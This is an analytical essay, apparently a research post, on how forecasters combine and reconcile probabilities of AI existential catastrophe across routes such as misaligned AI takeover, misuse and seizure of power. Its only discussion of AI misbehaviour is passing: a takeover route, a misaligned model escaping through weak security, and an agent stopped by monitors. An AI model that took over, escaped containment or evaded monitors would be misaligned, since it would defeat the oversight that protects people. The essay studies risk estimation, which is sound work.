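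The superforecasters' extinction figures may be an example of the first pattern. One would expect a total of twice the sum if forecasters disagreed about which danger was serious and most gave the others almost no probability. The forecasters could also have been thinking of causes outside the list. The medians alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### How a list changes what people think of

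Psychologists have found that people often give a higher probability to the parts of an event than to the event as a whole. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in a 1994 paper, *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for description A, called its support, the judged probability of A rather than B is

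P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Suppose A can happen in two ways, A₁ and A₂, which can't both occur. The theory, in the form that Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky gave it in 1997, holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The first inequality describes the unpacking effect. Spelling out the ways something could happen reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes them more vivid. The second means that people give the possibilities still more weight when they judge each one separately. The 1994 version treated the second pair of quantities as always equal. Rottenstreich and Tversky changed this after experiments in which, for example, students judged how likely a death was to be a homicide, or a homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger.

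As an invented example, suppose a respondent's knowledge of AI stays the same while the questions change. The phrase "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and the alternative has a support of 9, so the judged probability is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. When an interviewer asks about the routes separately, takeover has a support of 0.7, misuse 0.5 and seizure of power 0.3, each against an alternative that still has a support of about 9. The answers are 7.2%, 5.3% and 3.2%, which sum to 15.7%. If the interviewer instead asks one question that names all three routes, their combined support might be 1.3, and the answer would be 12.6%.

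In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Their average estimates were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. Other students estimated the chance of death from any natural cause, and their average was 58%.

Natural causes account for more than nine in ten American deaths, so the sum of the separate answers was closer to the truth than the direct answer, which was too low. If estimates for separate AI routes add up to more than the estimated total, respondents may likewise have forgotten some dangers when they gave the total.

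Expertise doesn't reliably prevent people from giving estimates that add up to more than 100%. In a 1995 study, Donald Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a real hospital patient to 52 doctors. Each doctor estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the chances should have summed to 100%, but the average answers summed to 164%. Saeri and colleagues' specialists were in much the same position, since each judged some of the risks and never had to reconcile their answers with everyone else's.

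People are also poor at noticing what a list leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. Given a full list of causes, people assigned 7.8% to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes, that figure should have risen to 46.8%, but it was only 14.0%. People answering a survey with three AI routes and an "other" box are therefore likely to assign too little probability to whatever the designers omitted.

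The number of options also affects estimates. Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that people lean toward giving every option an equal share. People asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day next week think of two possibilities, yes and no, and give Sunday a higher probability than people asked which of the seven days will be hottest. This may be why Grace and colleagues got a mean of 9% for one of five outcomes and 16.2% for a standalone question. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, with catastrophe as the highest level. Someone with no opinion who spread the points evenly would give every risk a 20% chance of catastrophe, and 24 such answers would sum to 480%.

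Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking can lower an estimate when the named examples are unusual, because people focus on those weak examples and neglect stronger ones. A question about "AI catastrophe, for instance through an AI-run cult" might draw a lower answer than one about AI catastrophe in general. Support theory alone also can't explain the tournament or the 2008 survey, since in both the total was larger than the sum.

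### Telling innocent mismatches from errors

An estimate for one route can exceed a published total without contradicting it if the two cover different periods. The median superforecaster's estimate of the total risk of catastrophe was 0.85% by 2030, 3.85% by 2050 and 9.05% by 2100. The 2.13% estimate for AI by 2100 is more than twice the total for 2030.

Some surveys report each scenario's share of the total risk instead of its overall probability. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and to say which scenario was responsible. If a scenario's share is 20% and the total risk from AI is 30%, the scenario's overall probability is 6%. Treating the 20% as a stand-alone risk would overstate that probability more than threefold.

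For the independent routes of 10%, 6% and 4% used earlier, net probabilities explain a gap of only 1.2 points between the sum of the routes and the total. If a forecaster with those routes states a total of 12%, the gap is 8 points, and something else must explain the rest. The routes may share causes, or the forecaster may have counted a catastrophe that needs both AI and human attackers under more than one route. A clear attribution rule would prevent this double counting.

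The estimate for a single route can even exceed the total without contradicting it. In the earlier example where lesser misuse disasters led to protective measures, the total was 12%, but the net probability of takeover, in a world without misuse, was 12.5%. A forecaster who reported both figures would seem to have made an elementary mistake.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
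| A route exceeds the total, and different people gave the two figures | Wording, different dates or definitions, or chance | Whether respondents saw the versions at random, and how far the means differ |
| A route exceeds the total in one person's answers | An error, or a net probability combined with forestalling | Whether the person imagined the other routes closed |
| One person's routes sum to slightly more than their total | Net probabilities, or rounding | Whether the gap matches the overlap expected under independence |
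| One person's routes sum to far more than their total | Joint catastrophes counted twice, strong shared causes, or unpacking | Where the person put joint cases, and whether their total rises once they see the list |
| One person's routes sum to less than their total | Missing routes, or stand-alone figures that leave out harmful interactions | The person's probability for "any other cause" |
| Medians don't add up but means do | Disagreement about which route is dangerous | Nothing, if each person's own figures add up |
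| Routes sum to exactly 100% | Shares of a catastrophe that respondents assumed had happened | The total by which to multiply them |
| Routes sum to more than 100% | Overlapping categories, net probabilities, or separate groups of specialists | Whether anyone answered for every route |

Most of these checks require each respondent's answers, which published summaries rarely include. Saeri and colleagues have released their data, but their experts rated only some of the risks, so few if any will have a complete set of answers to add up.

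Estimates for separate causes can be wrong even when they roughly add up to the total. The superforecasters' estimates for separate causes of catastrophe sum to 8.0%, fairly close to their total of 9.05%. Unpacking the total into separate causes could have inflated those estimates, while omitted causes could have made the sum too small, partly cancelling the first error.

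## Building a consistent estimate with interactions

A forecaster can prevent most of these mismatches by settling definitions before stating numbers, and can correct many of the rest afterwards. For example, nobody can say whether the route probabilities should add up to the total until they know which route includes a joint attack by terrorists and a misaligned system.

### The procedure

1. Fix the outcome and the horizon. One choice is an existential catastrophe of any kind, including a takeover that leaves people alive, before the end of 2046. Every figure must use the same outcome, end date and conditions, such as whether AGI arrives.
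2. Choose an attribution rule, and write down where catastrophes with several causes belong.
3. Ask for the total and for each route separately, and say whether the route figures should be crude or net.
4. Ask how often each catastrophe would have followed each of the others, in both directions, and how a survivable disaster would change each hazard.
5. Compare the answers and reconcile any that conflict.
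6. Recalculate the total with different interactions, including harmful ones.
7. Report the range of totals and the assumptions that produce its two ends.

In the third step, keeping related questions far apart helps. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which students judged statements such as "Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon", the same statement about Buzz Aldrin, and the statement that it was one or the other. Some students saw the related statements in a row, while others went through all 60 topics before returning to the first. Answers that added up were a better sign of knowledge when the questions were far apart, probably because students who saw them together could make their answers add up without knowing the facts. An interviewer could therefore ask for the total first and return to the routes after some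 unrelated questions.

Asking for ratios, such as how many times more likely takeover is than misuse, may also help. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites research that found an advantage in deriving probabilities from ratios. Training may help too. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts brief instruction in organising information, and their probabilities became more consistent immediately afterwards.

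The fourth step shows how large the overlap between routes should be. Let Cᵢ be the crude probability of route i, and let fᵢⱼ be the fraction of futures first lost to route i in which route j would otherwise have caused a catastrophe before the end date. If closing one route leaves the others unchanged, then

sum of net probabilities − total = Σ Cᵢ fᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of routes. Suppose a forecaster gives crude probabilities of 16% for takeover and 7% for misuse, and thinks takeover would have followed 30% of misuse catastrophes and misuse 10% of takeovers. The overlap is 7 × 0.3 + 16 × 0.1 = 3.7 points, and the net probabilities are 18.1% for takeover and 8.6% for misuse. If the forecaster had earlier put the net probability of takeover at 20%, the two answers would conflict, because 20% requires takeover to follow 57% of misuse catastrophes. Three routes need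 six such fractions and four routes need twelve.

A similar check applies to answers about disasters. The overall probability of takeover must equal the average of its probabilities with and without a disaster, weighted by how likely each case is. A forecaster who gives 15% after a disaster and 16% without one can't also give 17% overall. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) includes this check among the ten it applies to AI forecasts. These conditional forecasts still mix a disaster's effect with what it reveals about the world, so estimating the hazard multiplier requires a separate question about two futures in which only luck determines whether the disaster happens.

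### Moving to the nearest consistent set

When answers conflict, it is best to show them to the forecaster and ask which one to change. If that isn't possible, a computer can find the consistent set of probabilities closest to the stated ones. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* credits this "coherent approximation principle" to Osherson and Vardi, and measures closeness by the sum of the squared changes. The method also works for a panel whose members each answer only some of the questions. Applying it to the 2025 expert panel would still require adding a total and a rule for overlapping categories.

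Suppose a forecaster gives crude probabilities of 18% for takeover, 8% for misuse and 6% for seizure of power, but a total of 26%. The three probabilities sum to 32%, which is six points more than the total they should equal.

| | Takeover | Misuse | Seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 18% | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| Nearest by squared change | 16.5% | 6.5% | 4.5% | 27.5% |
| Nearest by KL divergence | 16.2% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 28.6% |

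The squared-change method takes 1.5 points from each route and adds 1.5 to the total. This cuts the probability of seizure of power by a quarter but that of takeover by only a twelfth. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) suggests other measures of distance, such as KL divergence, which treats a one-point change as larger when the probability is near 0% or 100%. The version used for the table lowers the odds of each route by the same 12%. The choice of measure changes the total by about a point, so it should be published with the other assumptions.

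*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for any inconsistent forecast, some consistent forecast scores better whatever happens. The theorem covers a broad class of scoring rules, including the squared-error penalty. In the example, the squared errors of all four stated figures add up to 0.1100 if no catastrophe happens and 1.2300 if takeover does. The squared-change adjustment lowers these penalties to 0.1091 and 1.2291.

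The adjustment is certain to improve the four figures taken together, but only slightly, and it can make a single figure worse. If no catastrophe happens, the adjusted total of 27.5% is a worse forecast than the original 26%. The improvement is also guaranteed only if the rule imposed is correct. Net probabilities should sum to more than the total whenever the routes overlap, so forcing their sum to equal the total would introduce an error.

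Experiments have found larger gains, but these partly reflect how bad the original answers were. In one, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four tribes. The four probabilities should have summed to 100%, but the sums averaged 154% in one group and 177% in the other. Adjusting the probabilities to sum to 100% cut the average error from 23 to 15 percentage points. The same adjustment cut the error of randomly generated answers from 33 points to 21, so much of the improvement didn't depend on the analysts' knowledge.

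Another approach gives more weight to people whose answers are more consistent. In the best case, this reduced the error of Collins and colleagues' student groups by 21.4% compared with a simple average. But consistency on other questions was a much weaker guide to accuracy, and weighting consistency very heavily sometimes gave too much influence to someone who was certain and wrong. This is a serious drawback when estimating existential risk, because a person who gives every route and the total a probability of zero is perfectly consistent.

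Forecasters who use language models face the same problem. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on stock returns and found that the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. But inconsistency increased when the questions linked several events, as questions about interacting routes do. Consistency also seems to be more a sign of accuracy than a cause of it. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted its forecasts to fit its answers to related questions. It passed more of the checks it had adjusted for, but its forecasts became no more accurate. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, used artificial problems with exact answers and found that disagreement between the answers to two equivalent questions revealed only 11% to 52% of the average error, so an estimate can pass every check and still be badly wrong.

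### How published models combine routes

A 2023 forum analysis uses a single probability distribution for loss of control and all other AI catastrophes. It starts from forecasts on the platform Metaculus, which imply a 17% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Dividing this by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26% if AGI arrives. The analysis splits the 26% among 16 scenarios, defined by the intensity of competition, the speed of AI progress, whether one system dominates, and whether AI is aligned. For each scenario, it estimates how often people would lose control and how often humanity would fail to recover. This gives a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control and 6.0% through other routes, or 11.7% in total.

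These figures add up because each catastrophe belongs to exactly one class. If a misaligned system undermines public debate and this leads to nuclear war, the whole catastrophe counts as loss of control. The scenarios also allow for shared causes, since intense competition affects several later estimates. But the routes divide a fixed 26%, so a larger share for loss of control leaves a smaller share for everything else, even if misuse is as dangerous as before. Each future contains at most one catastrophe, so the recoverable ones, which have a probability of 14.3%, cannot prevent or cause a later one.

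The analysis also shows why estimates should be compared under the same conditions. It compares its 11.7%, which assumes that AGI arrives, with an unconditional 12% derived from Metaculus. Dividing the 12% by the same 65% probability of AGI makes it conditional too, and gives about 18%.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a probability tree. Let p₁ be the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned, and p₄ the chance that an initially aligned system can't correct its goals when they later turn out to be harmful. Then

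p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The two paths are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. If all four probabilities are 50%, the first path contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. Solving initial misalignment would lower the total by only 6.25 points, because half of the futures saved from the first path would end in catastrophe through the second. Preemption between routes has the same effect. The paths also share p₁ and p₂, so halving the chance of a takeover would halve the probability of each path.

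Growiec and Prettner leave out misuse and accidents, so they say the total risk is higher than their model implies. How much higher depends on how far these risks overlap with the ones they model. A stand-alone misuse probability of 8% would raise the 18.75% to about 27% if misuse struck only in futures that otherwise escape doom, and to about 25% if it were independent of the modeled risks. It wouldn't raise the total at all if misuse struck only in futures that are already doomed.

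Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, count safeguards instead of routes. Humanity survives if technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, if a ban does, if powerful AI has goals that spare us, or if people can detect and disable dangerous systems. Each safeguard gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the risk of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 66%. For someone who gives each safeguard between 5% and 25%, the risk is between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, but 0.75⁴ is 32%.)

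The conditional probabilities account for any dependence between the safeguards, but only if forecasters assume the earlier safeguards have failed when they estimate the next one. Suppose each safeguard fails 75% of the time in careless worlds and 25% of the time in careful ones, and the two kinds of world are equally common. Each safeguard fails half the time overall, but all four fail in 16% of futures, compared with 6.25% if the failures were independent. Shared causes therefore raise the risk in a model where catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, but they lower the total risk from a list of routes whose individual probabilities are fixed.

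The safeguards can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues propose "accident leveraging", or using AI accidents to build support for a ban, but they recognise that preventing accidents removes such opportunities. An estimate of the chance of a ban should therefore account for how many accidents the other safeguards would allow. Cappelen and colleagues' figures can't be compared directly with a 20-year estimate, because they cover a few thousand years and don't count a loss of political control as destruction.

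### An estimate over 20 years

Suppose the yearly hazards are 1% for takeover, 0.4% for misuse and 0.3% for seizure of power. These figures are invented. We first assume that the routes are independent and the hazards are constant.

| | Takeover | Misuse | Seizure of power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per year | 1% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Net probability over 20 years | 18.1% | 7.7% | 5.8% | 31.6% |
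| Crude probability over 20 years | 17.0% | 6.8% | 5.1% | 28.8% |

The total risk is 1 − exp(−0.017 × 20), or 28.8%, and the crude probabilities sum to this figure apart from rounding. Preemption accounts for the whole 2.8-point gap between 28.8% and 31.6%.

Now add survivable disasters with a hazard of 3% a year, which gives a 45% chance of at least one in 20 years. If the first disaster permanently halves the takeover hazard, the survival formula for the illness-death model puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 84.0%. If it doubles the hazard, the chance is 78.1%. The chance of avoiding both misuse and seizure of power is exp(−0.007 × 20), or 86.9%, in either case. The totals are therefore

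1 − 0.840 × 0.869 = 27.0% if disasters halve the takeover hazard, and

1 − 0.781 × 0.869 = 32.1% if they double it.

The second total is above the 31.6% obtained by assessing each route alone and adding the results, but below 35.4%, the sum of the net probabilities once they include the effect of disasters. If halving and doubling are equally likely, the expected total is 29.6%.

The disaster hazard also provides a check on the misuse hazard. If every survivable disaster came from misuse, then 0.4 of every 3.4 misuse disasters, or 12%, would be existential. Someone who finds 12% too high must lower the misuse hazard or raise the disaster hazard. Attributing some of the survivable disasters to other causes raises the share further. If only half came from misuse, the share would be 0.4 of every 1.9, or 21%.

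The next table changes the assumptions. Where it mentions disasters, their hazard is 3% a year unless stated otherwise.

| Assumption | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Independent routes, no effect of disasters | 28.8% |
| Disasters halve the takeover hazard | 27.0% |
| The same, with disasters at 1% or 5% a year | 28.1% or 26.1% |
| Disasters double the takeover hazard | 32.1% |
| The same, with disasters at 1% or 5% a year | 30.1% or 33.7% |
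| Disasters halve the takeover hazard for five years, after which it returns to 1% | 28.1% |
| Disasters halve the takeover hazard for five years, after which it rises to 2% | 30.1% |
| Disasters halve the takeover hazard but double the hazard of seizure of power | 28.1% |
| Same net probabilities, but all the danger is in half of possible futures | 26.2% |
| Attacks that need both terrorists and misaligned AI add 0.2% a year | 31.6% |
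| All three hazards are half or twice as high | 15.6% or 49.3% |

Shared causes lower the total more than permanently halving the takeover hazard does, even though they protect nobody. If emergency powers granted after a disaster made it easier for a small group to seize control, more than half the benefit from a safer takeover route would disappear.

The total is 24.7% if all the danger is in half of possible futures and disasters halve the takeover hazard, and 34.8% if disasters double that hazard and joint attacks add 0.2% a year. The forecaster could report "about 29%, or 25% to 35% depending on how the routes interact". The hazards themselves are a larger source of uncertainty, since doubling or halving all of them changes the total much more than any interaction in the table does. A published estimate should also give the wider range that results from this uncertainty, so that readers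 don't mistake 25% to 35% for the full range.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Multiplying a yearly hazard by the number of years | The 20-year total in the example comes out at 34%, and the total for a century at 170% |
| Subtracting an overlap from crude probabilities | The total is below the sum, although each question asked which catastrophe would come first |
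| Forcing net probabilities to add up to the total | The overlap vanishes, although the forecaster said that some catastrophes would have followed others |
| Mixing figures that assume AGI with figures that don't | Dividing one of them by the probability of AGI changes the comparison |
| Counting forestalling twice | The takeover figure drops when disasters enter the model, although it already equalled the weighted average with and without a disaster |
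| Listing survivable disasters as a route | The total rises with the disaster hazard even when the multiplier is 1 |
| Using unconditional figures in a chain of safeguards | The forecaster never reconsiders a safeguard after hearing that the earlier ones have failed |
| Considering only helpful interactions | Every alternative total is at or below the one for independent routes |
| Treating consistency as accuracy | The only argument for the numbers is that they add up |

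## Choosing which route to reduce

An estimate of total risk can also help people decide which route to work on. In the 20-year estimate with independent routes and no effect of disasters, closing the misuse route alone lowers the total by 5.9 percentage points. If the takeover route is already closed, closing misuse lowers the total by 7.2 points. The second reduction is larger because fewer of the futures saved from misuse are later lost to takeover, not because misuse is more dangerous.

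### Why each success makes the next worth more

Let r₁ and r₂ be the net probabilities of two independent routes. Humanity survives only if it escapes both, so the chance of survival is

S = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

If a safety programme lowers r₁ by x, the chance of surviving both routes becomes (1 − r₁ + x)(1 − r₂), a gain of x(1 − r₂). The gain from reducing the risk of one route therefore equals the size of the reduction times the chance of surviving the other. Lowering r₂ later makes the reduction in r₁ worth more, and vice versa.

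| Probability of each route | Survival at the start | Gain from closing one route | Gain from then closing the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.01% | 0.99 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 81% | 9 points | 10 points |
| 50% | 25% | 25 points | 50 points |

At 10%, the second success is worth about 11% more than the first. At 50% it is worth twice as much.

The formula also implies that a one-point cut in the larger of two risks does more good, because cutting r₁ by one point raises the chance of survival (1 − r₂)/(1 − r₁) times as much as cutting r₂ by one point. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an extreme case in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% brings the overall chance of survival to 3.6%, whereas raising the 40% to 80% brings it to only 3.2%.

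Reducing the larger risk has a greater advantage if a project cuts risks by a proportion instead of a fixed number of percentage points. With routes at 20% and 10%, halving the larger raises survival by 10 × 0.9 = 9 points, and halving the smaller raises it by 5 × 0.8 = 4 points. *What's the best way to allocate resources towards decreasing existential risk?* considers halving a 20% risk more realistic than eliminating a 10% one. But it also expects each extra dollar spent on a risk to achieve less than the one before, which is a reason to spread a large budget over several routes.

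*A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* applies the same rule to people choosing a cause to work on. In its example, AI has a 90% chance of ending the world and biological risk has a 10% chance. To justify working on biological risk instead of AI, someone would have to be able to reduce it by nine times as many percentage points as they could reduce AI risk.

Ord discusses the effect in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. Elga cites the appendix for the point that the best use of resources depends on the existing chances of survival, and for the qualification that this makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. Ord's own estimates illustrate this. With unaligned AI at one in ten and engineered pandemics at one in 30, a one-point cut in the AI risk is worth only 7% more than a one-point cut in the pandemic risk. If the true AI risk were three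 times as high, which Ord thought quite possible, the cut in AI risk would be worth 38% more.

These calculations assume the routes are independent, and shared causes make the effect larger. Suppose two routes each have a 10% overall probability of causing catastrophe, and there is a 20% chance of a reckless race between developers. Each route has a 40% probability if the race happens and 2.5% if it doesn't. Eliminating one route then raises the probability of survival from 83.25% to 90%, a gain of 6.75 points, and eliminating the other adds 10 points. The second gain is 48% larger than the first, compared with 11% larger if the routes were independent.

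### How people divide a budget

Elga and colleagues tested whether people take the existing chances of survival into account. They asked participants in the United States to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on preventing three independent disasters. Participants saw each disaster's probability and how much it would fall if they spent the whole budget on that disaster. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. Each person solved six of 120 such problems.

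The best way to split a budget between disasters depends on each one's ratio of the current chance of surviving it to the percentage points that the whole budget would add to that chance. Money should go first to the disaster with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it reaches the next-lowest ratio, both disasters should get a share. Some disasters may get nothing.

As a simpler example with two disasters, suppose the chances of surviving them are 30% and 50%, and spending the whole $100 million budget on either would raise its chance by 40 percentage points. The best plan spends $75 million on the first and $25 million on the second, which brings both chances to 60% and the overall chance of survival to 36%. An even split gives 35%, as does spending everything on the first.

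Elga and colleagues found that participants divided the money too evenly. On a measure of evenness that reaches 1.10 for a perfect three-way split, the best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Some of this may come from averaging, because if two people each put everything on a different disaster, their average is an even split. But participants also gave too little to the disasters they were least likely to survive. In a simple model of their choices, the weight on the existing chance of survival was 0.97, while the best allocations implied 3.63. Participants did much better at favouring disasters that were cheap to reduce, with a weight of 2.39 compared with an ideal of 2.98.

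A second experiment described the same problems in terms of survival instead of disaster. One version also gave the factor by which spending the whole budget on a disaster would multiply the chance of surviving it, which is all participants needed to rank the disasters. Neither version improved the allocations. Of the people who saw these factors, 59% failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions. The results cover only the 2,072 of about 3,600 recruits who passed.

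Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one. They acknowledge that their participants were members of the public, not policymakers, and that real spending usually has diminishing returns.

When Elga presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Vasco questioned whether the effect mattered in practice. The paper's example uses disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which together leave humanity less than a 0.1% chance of survival. Vasco thought the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term was close to 100%, so people could add up the reductions in risk and fund whichever project removes the most risk per dollar. He argued that this works well even for risks of 10%. Elga replied that if the chances of surviving two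 risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the first is worth 10% more than an equal improvement in the second. If the chances are 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when every chance of survival is above 90%.

Vasco is right about independent risks of that size, because projects can easily differ tenfold in cost-effectiveness and a 10% correction will rarely change their order. The correction matters more to a pessimist who puts takeover at 50% and misuse at 10%, because reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 1.8 times as much as reducing misuse risk by the same amount. If the risks share causes, simply adding them can also be unreliable at 10%, as the race example shows.

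People may neglect the larger risks even when all the risks are small. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants went through 100 trials with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which wiped out their accumulated bonus and ended their earnings. Each £0.02 they spent on a trial halved its risk. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. This mistake is more basic than the one Elga and colleagues studied, because halving a 10% risk removes four times as many percentage points as halving a 2.5% risk, whatever other dangers exist.

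### Whether preventing disasters has a hidden cost

Closing a route also prevents its smaller disasters, which might have led to protective measures. In the illness-death example, the takeover hazard is 2% a year until a disaster permanently halves it. These disasters reduce the 20-year takeover risk from 33.0% to 27.7%, so preventing all of them while changing nothing else would raise it by 5.3 percentage points. This seems to imply that safety researchers should let some disasters happen.

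These disasters do terrible harm, but they could still reduce expected deaths by making a takeover less likely. If a takeover would kill all of the world's roughly eight billion people, a disaster that killed a million would need to lower the chance of takeover by only 0.0125 percentage points to prevent as many deaths on average as it caused. The harm outweighs any plausible benefit only for the very largest disasters. One that killed a tenth of humanity would have to lower the chance of takeover by ten percentage points.

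Many people would still reject the trade, because the victims' deaths would be certain while the benefit would depend on how politicians reacted. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls it callous to hope for disasters that make safety work easier, and says that looking for benefits in them distracts people from preventing them. A reply to the post suggests hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", moments when politicians and the public are unusually attentive. People can prepare for a disaster without wanting one, but the new wording doesn't help an official decide whether to fund a safeguard that might prevent a useful warning.

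The uncertain effect of disasters helps that official more. If disasters could either halve or double the takeover hazard, preventing them has a hidden downside only for someone who thinks the chance of halving is above 62%, the break-even point.

That much confidence is hard to justify, because many steps have to succeed before a disaster leads to useful restraint. But someone who had studied the evidence and put the chance of halving at 80% would expect prevention to raise the takeover risk by 2.5 points, so uncertainty alone doesn't remove the problem for everyone.

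Society may be able to get the protective response that a disaster would prompt without the disaster itself. Tests, near misses and disclosure can reveal a danger before it kills anyone, and any measures they lead to can start sooner. Cutting the takeover hazard by 19%, immediately and permanently, would reduce the 20-year risk to 27.7%, the same as waiting for disasters that halve the hazard.

There are some precedents. OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 after incidents that killed nobody, and harmless laboratory accidents preceded the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research. Ord (2024) says in *The Precipice revisited* that growing public awareness of advanced AI's dangers had led governments to put more emphasis on regulating it. None of these responses shows that a lasting 19% cut is achievable, and people can ignore a test result more easily than a mass killing.

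But even a partial response reduces how much preventing disasters raises takeover risk. Suppose tests and disclosure lower the takeover hazard from 2% to 1.5% a year, and a disaster would still lower it to 1%. The 20-year takeover risk is then 25.9% if every disaster is prevented and 23.1% if none is, so prevention raises the risk by 2.8 points instead of 5.3. The 25.9% risk is also lower than the 27.7% risk with no disasters prevented and no tests or disclosure.

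Safeguards can also preserve much of the warning a disaster would have given. A company that screens DNA orders could report the dangerous ones it blocks, and an AI developer could publish what an agent tried to do before its monitors stopped it. Such reports should leave out details that would help an attacker.

### Measures that help whatever effect disasters have

The next table compares three measures in the illness-death example. The prepared response lowers the takeover hazard after a disaster by a quarter.

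| Takeover risk over 20 years | Disasters halve the hazard | Disasters have no effect | Disasters double the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 27.7% | 33.0% | 41.6% |
| Halve the takeover hazard before and after disasters | 15.0% | 18.1% | 23.7% |
| Prepare a better response to disasters | 26.2% | 30.4% | 37.6% |
| Halve the number of disasters | 29.9% | 33.0% | 38.0% |

Alignment research that works and stronger containment of AI systems lower the takeover risk in every column. Preparation, such as drafting laws before a disaster, also lowers it, and helps most where disasters would otherwise do the most damage to policy.

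Work on shared causes is also a good choice under uncertainty. In the earlier example of two routes and a reckless race, halving the chance of the race raises the chance of survival by 5.9 percentage points, almost as much as closing one of the routes completely. Better security at AI companies could similarly make it harder for criminals to steal a model and for a misaligned model to escape.

For takeover risk, the value of preventing survivable misuse disasters depends more on their effect. But the table omits the deaths they would cause and the chance that one would prove existential. If more than about 12% of disasters were existential, halving their number would lower total existential risk even in the first column. DNA screening is therefore easy to defend even though it may have a hidden downside, especially if screening companies report what they find.

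Disclosing evidence that an AI system is a powerful weapon may encourage a rival to build one. Evidence that a system is hard to control carries less of this risk, because it gives every developer a reason for caution. Developers can reduce the danger by telling regulators the details of a new capability and telling the public mainly about failures of control.

Whether to delay AI development in general depends on the balance between the routes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the other existential risks, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low. This is only a rule of thumb, because even a large risk from AI gives no reason to wait if research can't reduce it.
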